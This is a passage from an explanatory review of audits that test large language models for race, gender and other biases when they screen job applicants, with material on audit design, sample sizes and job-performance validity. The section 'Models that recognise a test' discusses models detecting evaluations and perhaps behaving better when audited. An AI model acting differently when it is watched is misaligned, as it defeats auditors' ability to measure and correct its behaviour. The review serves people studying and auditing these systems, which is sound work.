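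Finally, they compared the answers within each pair. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2023 model in the group, gave both copies the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs, and those pairs reveal nothing about a preference. In 953 pairs only the White-named candidate got a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named candidate did. The gap in favour of White names is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

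McNemar's test checks whether this difference could be luck. If the race of the name made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would behave like coin tosses, and about 698 would go each way, with a standard error of √1,396 / 2, or about 19. The actual figure, 953, is more than 13 standard errors above 698. In two unmatched groups of the same size, the same gap would have been only about 8 standard errors, because differences between the candidates would have added noise. The extra precision from matching is useful to an agency that can test only a few hundred applications.

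### Real applications for teaching posts

Gaebler and colleagues used the 801 Texas teaching applications described earlier, whereas many experiments use invented résumés or public ones with the names removed. Of the applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were White and 10% were Hispanic. To separate bias in the model from real differences between applicants, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders. They asked each model to rate the resulting 6,408 files from 1 to 5.

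Details other than the name can reveal an applicant's race or gender in a real file, such as a mention of a husband, a historically Black college or a quote from a pupil who calls her "Ms." The researchers replaced names, titles and pronouns throughout, blanked out references to spouses and children, and assigned each version one of three large Texas universities at random. They used a statistical model to pick the 20 full names from North Carolina's voter file that most strongly signalled each group.

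The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this check, a result of "no bias" might only mean that the model had missed the cue to the applicant's identity.

*Auditing Large Language Models for Race & Gender Disparities* (Gaebler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The first version of the study covered eight models. The published article's *Supplemental Material* lists eleven from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, the newest from mid-2024. The models differed from one another more on race than on gender, and Mistral's showed smaller racial gaps. If the district had hired everyone above a given score, hiring rates would have differed between groups by a few percentage points, with the largest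 differences at the highest pass marks.

For any one applicant, random variation affected the rating more than the name did. In preliminary runs, ratings of the same application varied by around half a point on the five-point scale. The researchers designed the experiment to detect average differences of a tenth of a point, which requires thousands of ratings.

The team then tested other explanations on GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt four times by translating it into another language and back, dropped the request for a written summary in one run, and left out the interview transcripts in another. The pattern persisted each time. To check whether the model was matching teachers to the district's racially diverse pupils, they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly White one in West Virginia, but the gaps remained. The gaps also remained when the prompt told the model to follow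 the EEOC's guidelines on discrimination, so an agency should not assume that such an instruction will fix the problem.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the cause is post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. They do this partly to correct bias, and may overcorrect. The experiment does not test this explanation.

Mixtral 8x7B, one of the Mistral models, gave unusable answers to about a quarter of its prompts, and did so 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian versions than for White ones. The study set those answers aside as missing data. A hiring system that treated a missing score as a rejection would create a racial gap that doesn't appear in the ratings.

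The results come from one district and one occupation, and as far as the researchers know, the district did not use an algorithm to evaluate applicants. The researchers caution that the findings may not apply to other jobs or applicant pools, and that other experiments had found gaps in the opposite direction.

### Race and gender together

One of those opposite results comes from a different technology, embedding models, which run similarity searches. Wilson and Caliskan found significant preferences for White-associated names in 85.1% of their comparisons and for female-associated names in only 11.1%. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was. According to the University of Washington's summary, the three models never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

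How often a name appears in ordinary text also affected the results, so part of the gap may reflect rare names as well as race, though applicants with those names are disadvantaged whatever the cause. The finding is out of date for chat models, but it still matters for hiring systems that begin with a similarity search.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, assigning experience, education, skills and names at random instead of using exact pairs. Five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored the résumés from 0 to 100. With so many résumés, the groups should be equally qualified on average, so a difference in their average scores suggests that the names affected the scores.

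An and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the full results for GPT-3.5. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. An audit that looked only at race would have missed most of this. Averaging the men and women in each race gives a Black–White gap of

(0.38 − 0.30) / 2 − (0.22 + 0) / 2 = −0.07 points,

which is barely distinguishable from chance. The advantage for Black women nearly cancels the penalty for Black men.

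Even an average loss of 0.30 points out of 100 can affect who passes. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a loss of that size would result if 6% of Black men dropped by one five-point step, and some of those drops would cross the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of résumés reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men. Black women were 1.7 points more likely to pass than similar White men, and White women were 1.4 points more likely.

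*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary on VoxDev, reports that all five models favoured women and most penalised Black men. The preprint also found that the penalty for Black men was smaller and the advantage for women larger when the candidates lived in California or New York than when they lived in Florida, Georgia or Texas. Five states are too few to establish that state politics explains the difference. The résumés were simpler and more uniform than real ones, and the jobs were all entry-level, so the results may not extend to a senior analyst post.

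Models do not favor Black women in every task. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked models for advice about named people in situations such as negotiating the price of a car, and names associated with Black women got the worst outcomes. The pattern held across 42 prompt templates, but An and colleagues' result is the better guide to résumé scoring because most screening models don't give this kind of advice.

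### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.12 points, but none of the thirteen later models that Gao and colleagues tested significantly favoured them. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are weak enough that they could be due to chance, given fourteen tests. The other four showed no clear gap.

The gender results changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve later models with gender results, ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no clear gap.

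OpenAI's models show the clearest change over time. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that early models reproduced the bias in their training text, and that developers then overcorrected but have since refined their methods.

There is very little evidence for the last step of that account. Three other 2026 models in the audit still favoured Black names. One of them, the Chinese model GLM-5.1, was the newest of the fourteen and had the second-largest gap in that direction, at 1.60 points.

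The first step is also uncertain because it depends on GPT-3.5 alone. Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated minority candidates and women higher, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women and penalised Black men. Those experiments used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the model, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening audits of the same version that also disagreed. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) points out that such studies differ in their models, materials, cues and measures all at once, so comparing them cannot show which choice caused their results to differ.

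Newer chat models seem seldom to favour White men when asked to select candidates. Castleman and colleagues found that White men generally fared worst in models that showed gaps between groups, and several experiments on gender fit this pattern. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten LLMs were biased against men in at least one industry, with healthcare the most affected. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini picked the woman in 54.8% of man–woman pairs, though candidate order affected its choices far more than gender did.

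GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, so White-named candidates got only about 2% more callbacks than Black-named candidates, compared with 50% more in the 2004 experiment with human employers. But because GPT-3.5 rejected so few people, the same gap meant that it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

Most of the gaps in the audit would leave an impact ratio well above 0.8. Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model, is an exception. Its yes rate was about 25% overall and 5.8 percentage points higher for women than for men. That is roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio of 0.79, so the name and gender cue alone would put this model below the four-fifths threshold. An agency may be able to interview far fewer than 25% of the applicants for a popular government job, and at low selection rates a gap of a few points is a large proportion of one group's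 chances.

Even a model with no average gap may be making arbitrary decisions. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two copies in 7.4% of pairs, but the reversals went in each direction about equally often. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b also had no significant racial gap, yet it accepted only 13% of candidates, and it rejected the matched copy of about 45% of those it accepted. Some reversals may be random, because a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers.

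Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, so their tables cannot show whether newer models still penalize Black men. An advantage for Black women could hide that penalty, as it nearly did in GPT-3.5. An agency that runs its own test should report results for each combination of race and gender. The audit also used mostly smaller, cheaper models and turned off the GPT-5 models' hidden reasoning, so an agency that buys a larger model or leaves reasoning on would need new results.

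### Selection and pay can point in opposite directions

A model that favours women as candidates may still recommend paying them less. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) used 120 real résumés, changing only the names or pronouns. Seven models were asked, in separate queries, how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay. Across the models, women were rated more qualified than men and were 14.5% more likely to get the job, but all the models except GPT-4 and Google's Gemini recommended lower pay for women.

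The pay gap averaged under three cents on the dollar across industries. The paper appeared in April 2026, but it draws on Gerszberg's 2024 master's thesis and tests models from that period, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

A larger experiment from November 2026 also found a pay gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. Every model, in both roles, gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race varied much more between models.

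The two versions of a résumé differed in name, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. To separate the effects of the names and descriptions, the researchers crossed them on 300 résumés, so that some men were "empathetic" and some women "decisive". They ran this test on four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

The male-coded words raised the salary estimate in every model and both roles. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. Swapping names alone would therefore have missed a substantial part of the gap. But the researchers chose the words to fit stereotypes, so the experiment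 does not measure the gap for words that real applicants use.

Salary estimates matter less to agencies with fixed pay scales than to private firms, but they could still affect a public job offer if an official used one to choose a grade or starting step.

The table puts the experiments roughly in order of the models they tested.

| Models | Experiment | Task | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
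| Three embedding models | Wilson and Caliskan | Similarity search | Mostly favoured White names | Rarely favoured women |
| GPT-3.5 | Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | Favoured White names by 2.12 points | Favoured men by 1.92 points |
| Seven models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4 | Gerszberg and colleagues | Hiring; pay | Not tested | Favoured women in hiring, men in pay in most models |
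| Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Most penalised Black men | All favoured women |
| Eleven models, up to mid-2024 | Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Slightly favoured non-White candidates | Slightly favoured women |
| Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Varied by model | All favoured men |
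| Nine models from 2024 and 2025 | Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | Six favoured Black names; three had no clear gap | Seven of eight favoured women; one had no clear gap |
| Four models from 2026 | Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | Three favoured Black names; GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap | Three favoured women; GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap |

### Disability, age, dialect and veteran status

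There is much less evidence on other traits. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave LLMs candidates with the same race, gender, qualifications and experience. The models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who chose not to answer. An agency can avoid this effect by keeping voluntary disclosure forms out of the model's input, but a disability that the résumé reveals is harder to hide. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Glazko and colleagues (2024) in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it.

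Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. This bias is a particular concern for models that score interview transcripts, and auditors would not detect it by swapping the names on a transcript.

Age is harder to test with this method. A 60-year-old whose work history is identical to a 30-year-old's has decades unaccounted for, and a model may respond to that gap rather than to age. Gao et al. and Keita et al. both kept age the same across versions, so their results don't apply to age claims like those in *Mobley v. Workday*.

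None of these experiments varied veteran status, although public employers particularly need to know its effect. An agency could test it by adding military service to one of two identical applications for a job where the crediting plan gives no points for that service. The model should give both copies the same score before staff add veterans' preference points.

### What matched pairs leave out

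An agency's selection rates depend partly on who applies and how harshly the model scores. When Gaebler and colleagues ran their eleven models on the unaltered applications, almost all produced an impact ratio below 0.8 at some pass mark. Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so with a pass mark of 5 its impact ratio for both groups was zero. Nobody could have predicted this from the matched experiment, in which the models generally gave minority versions slightly higher ratings. Published bias audits, which use data on real selections, are a better source on selection rates.

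Keeping everything else identical also removes information that may carry bias. Gaebler and colleagues replaced every applicant's college so that it would not contradict the assigned race, so their experiment could not have detected a penalty for attending a historically Black college. An agency could test for that penalty separately by changing only the college, provided the two colleges were otherwise comparable.

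Even a name is an imperfect cue for race, since it also suggests a person's education, income and citizenship. Models also don't always infer the identity the researcher intended. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each version was meant to represent, they recognised Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but White versions in only 8% of answers, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Some apparent racial gaps may therefore be between candidates with an obvious minority identity and candidates with no obvious identity.

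Comparing two named versions can also miss an effect that both share. Webster included résumés with no name as controls. Some models scored the named versions lower than the nameless one whichever group the name suggested, and others scored them higher. An agency that removed names from some files but not others could create a score difference unrelated to race or sex.

Matched pairs also provide no evidence about job performance, because both versions describe the same person. Gaebler and colleagues looked informally at the ratings and found that the top-rated candidates generally had more experience and gave more polished interview answers. They had no data on how well any of the applicants later taught.

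## How audit design changes the measured bias

Two competent audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions about its racial and gender bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits. Two found that models favoured groups that have historically faced discrimination, four found that models penalised them, and two had mixed results. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. Much of the rest may come from how the researchers set up the tests, and some from chance.

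### Scoring, choosing and ranking

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 LLMs a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The models chose the better-qualified candidate, then chose again with the names swapped. Over about 30,700 decisions in 70 professions, they picked the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, and all 22 significantly favoured women.

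When the same models scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average score was only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores), and no model had a significant gap. All 22 models would therefore have passed an audit based on scores, even though they would all have failed one based on forced choices.

Rozado argues that side-by-side comparison reveals a bias that separate scoring hides. But a forced choice also prevents the model from calling two candidates equal, so a very slight preference can determine which one it picks. Under either explanation, the forced-choice result is the relevant one for an agency that compares applicants in pairs, and the scoring result is the relevant one for an agency that scores them separately.

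Lukk tested the effect of format on 14 models, using appeals for charitable aid. When the models rated each appeal separately on a scale of 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants. When they compared appeals side by side and ranked them, that advantage disappeared, and Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places lower than White claimants. These gaps are small, but the direction of bias evidently can depend on the format.

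### The September 2026 test in hiring

*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, from September 2026, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers took 12 nameless profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked profiles in groups of four, with ties allowed. The experiment used 40,726 requests, including later checks. The researchers chose their main question in advance, which was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants would change direction between rating and ranking.

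None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, chance alone would make about two of the 36 look significant.

In hiring, Black names gained 0.047 rating points, about half of Lukk's figure, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The yes rates differed by 0.2 percentage points on a base of 56%. In the rankings, the average places differed by 0.008. This estimate includes 3,000 extra requests that the researchers added after seeing an imprecise first result, and it rules out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found for Asian claimants. The lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large.

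To check that a null result would not simply reflect a test too weak to find a gap, the researchers planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The test measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 but could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. The researchers also ran Lukk's original appeals through the same five models and found gaps in the same directions, but the estimates were too imprecise to count as a replication. The reversal may be specific to the aid appeals or may depend on forbidding ties.

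The way an audit assigns names to applications can easily create an apparent bias. In one side test, a reworded instruction seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black names, but the schedule had happened to put those names on weaker applications. Comparing scores for the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

### Order of presentation

In that experiment, the order of the applications had the largest effect of any part of the audit's design. Being listed first raised an application by 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so the order effect is comparable to the demographic effects but not clearly larger.

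The order of the candidates mattered far more when models had to choose between two of them. The 22 models Rozado tested chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and the preference for the first position was significant in 21 of them. An auditor who always listed the man first could have concluded that most of these models favour men.

The preferred position also depends on the candidates' quality. In *Fragile preferences*, models tended to choose the first of two strong résumés but the second of two weak ones. When a man and a woman competed, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. That figure overstates the effect for ordinary applications, because the researchers selected pairs for which reversing the order changed the answer.

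Randomising the order stops any group from benefiting systematically, but individual applicants still win or lose by luck. Running both orders reveals this order effect but doesn't always resolve it, because the model may pick the first candidate each time. *Fragile preferences* recommends repeating the comparison at a higher temperature, so that the answers vary. Suppose a model scores candidate A at 5 and candidate B at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whoever comes first. Without randomness, the first candidate always wins. If the difference between the scores varies uniformly by up to 0.4 either way, B wins 37.5% of the time when listed second and 87.5% when listed first. B therefore wins 62.5% of the time overall, which reveals the preference for B. An agency could repeat close comparisons this way or send them to an official.

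### Names and other signals of group membership

Because names also suggest social class, auditors should choose names that imply similar levels of education and income across racial groups, though few names differ only in the race they suggest. Models can also favor individual names within a group. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials, although the researchers had picked both as generic White American names. With only two or three names per group, an auditor could mistake such a preference for racial bias. For this reason, Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group.

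Measured bias can change with the cue used to signal a person's demographic group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels such as "Black male", and these cues led to different conclusions about the same models. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models showed less bias in their decisions when a name replaced an explicit label. Rozado found a similar effect in hiring, where adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%. An agency should test the cues that appear in its own files, which may include a name, a college and a spoken interview but seldom include a racial label.

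### Employer context and selectivity

Most audits give the model a short prompt with little information about the employer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether a fuller prompt changes the result. Its first test was simple and used real IT résumés under different names, a yes-or-no question about an interview, and an instruction not to discriminate. The average racial gap in this test was below 2 percentage points for all seven models.

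The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from about 2 points to more than 11. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of roughly 6 to 9 points. These gaps all favoured Black candidates, and gaps in favour of women were generally smaller. The gaps persisted when the researchers cut the passages about diversity from Meta's description, and when they used Palantir's description for a job in Texas.

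The pass rate partly explains the difference in measured bias. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test but only 40% in the realistic one. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a preference for one group can change few decisions. Gemma-2 27B, which still accepted 80% with Meta's description, had an average gap of only about 2 points. An auditor who tests a model at a high pass rate may therefore miss a bias that appears when the agency has few interview places.

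A gap of a given size also lowers the impact ratio more when the model accepts fewer candidates. Under one of the anti-bias instructions, GPT-4o explained its reasoning before answering and accepted 85% of White-named and 88% of Black-named candidates, an impact ratio of 0.96. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10%, it accepted 14 of 222 White-named candidates and 28 of 222 Black-named ones. The gap grew only from about 3 percentage points to 6, but the impact ratio fell to 0.5.

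The models also applied the 10% limit inconsistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted more than half of the candidates, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost everyone, so the researchers used the older model for that test. An agency that upgraded from the older model to the newer one without changing its prompt would have rejected far more applicants.

These experiments covered only IT jobs at private companies and omitted detailed job descriptions. They also used older models than the September 2026 test, which had minimal prompts. It is still unknown whether the newer models would remain even-handed when given a government job announcement and a low pass rate.

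### Instructions not to discriminate

Karvonen and Marks compared four anti-bias instructions. The table gives the racial gap, in percentage points in favour of Black candidates, for four of the models with Meta's description.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder that discrimination is illegal | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
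| Strong warning against favouring or penalising any group | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Request to check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Long statement of fairness principles | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

No instruction worked best for every model. The short reminder did best with GPT-4o and worst with Claude, and the longest text was never the best of the four. The results also show that an instruction that seems to work in a simple test can fail in a realistic one. They do not measure how large the gaps would have been without an instruction, because every run included one.

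In the September 2026 test, by contrast, rewording the instructions had no detectable effect on the racial gap after the researchers corrected their name schedule. Rewording the same request may matter less than adding information about the employer or the selection standard. The agency should still test its final instructions, because nobody can yet predict which additions will matter.

Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for comparing its decisions on résumés that differ only in name and pronouns. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only these details changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, it described a Black woman's government experience as transferable and recommended an interview. It then rejected a White man with the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military. Either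 explanation would look reasonable to an official who saw only one of them.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. Each layer of a model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. They averaged the activations separately for texts about Black people and texts about White people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction *u* along which the model appears to represent race. They did the same for gender.

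While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. Everything at right angles to that direction stays the same, so the model should retain the other information from its input.

Editing the models reduced the average gaps across the four instructions to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. But with one instruction, the gender gap in Gemma-3 12B rose from 3.6 to 5.4 points. The model's overall acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less. The researchers did not test whether the edited models still picked the better-qualified applicants.

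The method also requires access to the model's internal workings. An agency has that access if it runs an open model on its own computers, but generally not if it uses a commercial model over the internet. The vendor would then have to make the change.

### Why removing names is not enough

Redaction works only if the name is the main clue to group membership. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose both sexes equally often. But LLMs had written those CVs under instructions to leave out gender cues. The labels also affected the choices, since the models chose "Candidate A" 52.3% of the time. Random identification numbers might avoid that problem, but an agency would have to check.

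Real application files contain more clues to race and gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research suggesting that employers can infer an applicant's gender from the language of a résumé. A simple statistical model could still infer race and gender from Gaebler and colleagues' redacted teaching applications.

Karvonen and Marks tested college affiliation as a clue to race. They removed the names from résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. Some versions named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others named Georgetown or Emory. When the prompt included Meta's description, all four open models favoured the Howard and Morehouse versions, by up to 13 points.

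The colleges differ in more than the race of their students, so the models might have responded to prestige or something else. However, the internal edit, which the researchers built from separate texts about race and gender, greatly reduced the average college gap. This suggests the models treated the college partly as a sign of race.

An agency could also remove colleges, clubs, addresses and distinctive wording, but some of that content describes real qualifications. Redacting details the job doesn't require is still worthwhile. The agency should then test the redacted files by varying the clues that remain.

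### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises an audit might behave better than it does in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts of chats and computer tasks. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. The experiment did not measure whether models notice tests unprompted or act differently when they recognise one.

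Lukk's results are consistent with a change in behaviour. When several appeals for aid differed only in the claimants' race, nearly all the models split $10,000 equally, and the average gap between White and other claimants was $36. When the appeals also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious, the gap rose to $121. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the test or learned a standard response to questions that look like bias tests. Equal treatment is also the right answer when nothing relevant differs.

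The September 2026 researchers included control groups of four applications that were identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood. The models tied the applications in all of these groups, as they did in all the groups that differed in race, so the equal treatment was not specific to race. But when the researchers asked what each request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds as fairness or bias tests. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models tied the applications because they recognised a test or because they ordinarily treat matching applications the same way.

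The models described only 2% of the disguised groups, and almost none of the single applications, as fairness tests. When the researchers offered "a test of fairness" as a multiple-choice option, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised groups. The option itself evidently prompted the answer, because the models also chose it for 74% of similar groups with no racial contrast.

None of these experiments shows a hiring model hiding a bias because it detected an audit, but an agency can still easily reduce that risk. It should never show the model two copies of one application together. It can mix altered copies into batches of ordinary files and run them through the same software, prompt, pass mark and output format it uses for real applicants. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of recruitment models, also recommends testing on real applicant data and repeating the test after every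 model update.

### How many pairs a test needs

Some audits disagree only because their samples are too small. In a yes-or-no test with matched pairs of applications, a pair scores 0 if both applications get the same answer. If the answers differ, it scores +1 or −1, depending on which application gets the yes. The gap is the average score. If the answers differ in a share *p* of the *n* pairs, the standard error of the gap is about √(p/n).

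To have an 80% chance of producing a significant result (at least 1.96 standard errors), a test needs a true gap *d* of about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The number of pairs needed is therefore

n ≈ 2.8² × p / d² = 7.84 × p / d².

If 10% of pairs split, detecting a 2-percentage-point gap takes 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 pairs. A half-point gap is a quarter of that size, so detecting it takes 16 times as many pairs, or about 31,000.

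In Gao and colleagues' racial comparisons, the share of split pairs, where the model decided differently on the two applicants, ranged from about 2% to 15% across models. Detecting a 2-point gap would have taken about 450 to 3,000 pairs, depending on the model, and the study had 24,024. Karvonen and Marks had 222 pairs for each open model and instruction, enough to reliably detect a gap of about 6 points if 10% split. The large gaps they found in realistic settings are therefore more convincing than any single result near zero.

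An agency with 1,400 past applications could make one pair from each and reliably detect a gap of about 2.4 points. Using several pairs of names on each application helps, but less than adding new applications, because the rest of the text stays the same. A separate result for Black men or Black women needs its own set of pairs.

The agency should choose the sample size according to its pass rate. If it advances 5% of the favoured group, a gap of 1 percentage point lowers the impact ratio to 0.8. If only one of the two applications advances in 4% of pairs at that pass mark, the audit needs about 3,100 pairs to detect the gap.

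## Tests of whether the scores predict job performance

A model whose scores don't depend on applicants' names may still pick poor employees. To find out whether high scorers do the job better, an auditor has to compare the scores with another measure. Researchers have used recruiters' ratings, past hiring decisions and records of later job performance. Performance records are the closest of these to what an agency wants to know, and to what the law means by "job-related", but they are the hardest to get.

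### Agreement with recruiters and with past hiring

The quickest test is to check whether the model's scores agree with an expert's. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, had six LLMs score written answers from two assessments of how well aspiring school principals hire teachers. The more capable models, given more detailed prompts, agreed strongly with trained human scorers. Such agreement is useful to an agency that has already validated its scoring guide, because it suggests the model can do the same scoring faster. But if the human scorers give higher scores for polished prose that the job doesn't need, a model that agrees with them will too.

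Recruiters' judgement is often a poor standard for testing a model's scores. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that employees tended to leave sooner when managers made exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations. A model that closely imitated those managers would make the same exceptions.

Past hiring decisions are plentiful, but they don't show whether the employer chose the right people. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of its own résumé data. Webster recounts that the tool penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two all-women colleges. If Amazon had judged the tool by how well it matched past decisions, that penalty might have improved its result.

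### Performance data cover only the people hired

Performance records avoid this problem but create another, because an agency never sees how the people it rejected would have done. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and the agency hires the top 10% by score. Everyone it hires has a high score, and the spread of scores among them is only about 41% of the spread among all applicants. If scores and performance follow a normal distribution, the correlation among the people hired falls to

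0.4 × 0.41 / √(0.4² × 0.41² + 1 − 0.4²) ≈ 0.18.

An auditor who took that figure at face value would think the score is less than half as predictive as it really is. The auditor would also need about 240 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.18, but the agency with 1,400 applicants would have only 140.

Statisticians can correct for the absence of low scorers who weren't hired, but the simple correction assumes that the agency selected on the score alone. If managers hired a few low scorers because of excellent interviews, those people will probably perform unusually well for their scores, and the score will seem to predict performance less well than it does.

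A better design is to score every applicant, hide the scores from the people who make hiring decisions, and compare the scores of those hired with their performance a year later. Scoring the old applications of current employees is quicker, but the worst performers may already have left. Either design needs a careful measure of performance, because supervisors' ratings can be biased, people leave jobs for reasons unrelated to ability, and misconduct also matters in armed or custodial work.

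### Eightfold's comparison

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared Match Score, a product of the hiring software company Eightfold, with nine general-purpose LLMs. All four authors work for Eightfold, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

One study used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024, with names and contact details removed. It counted candidates as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, so it measured agreement with past hiring rather than job performance.

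The main accuracy measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table also shows the lowest impact ratio each model produced for any group.

| Model | AUC | Lowest ratio by sex | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
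| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

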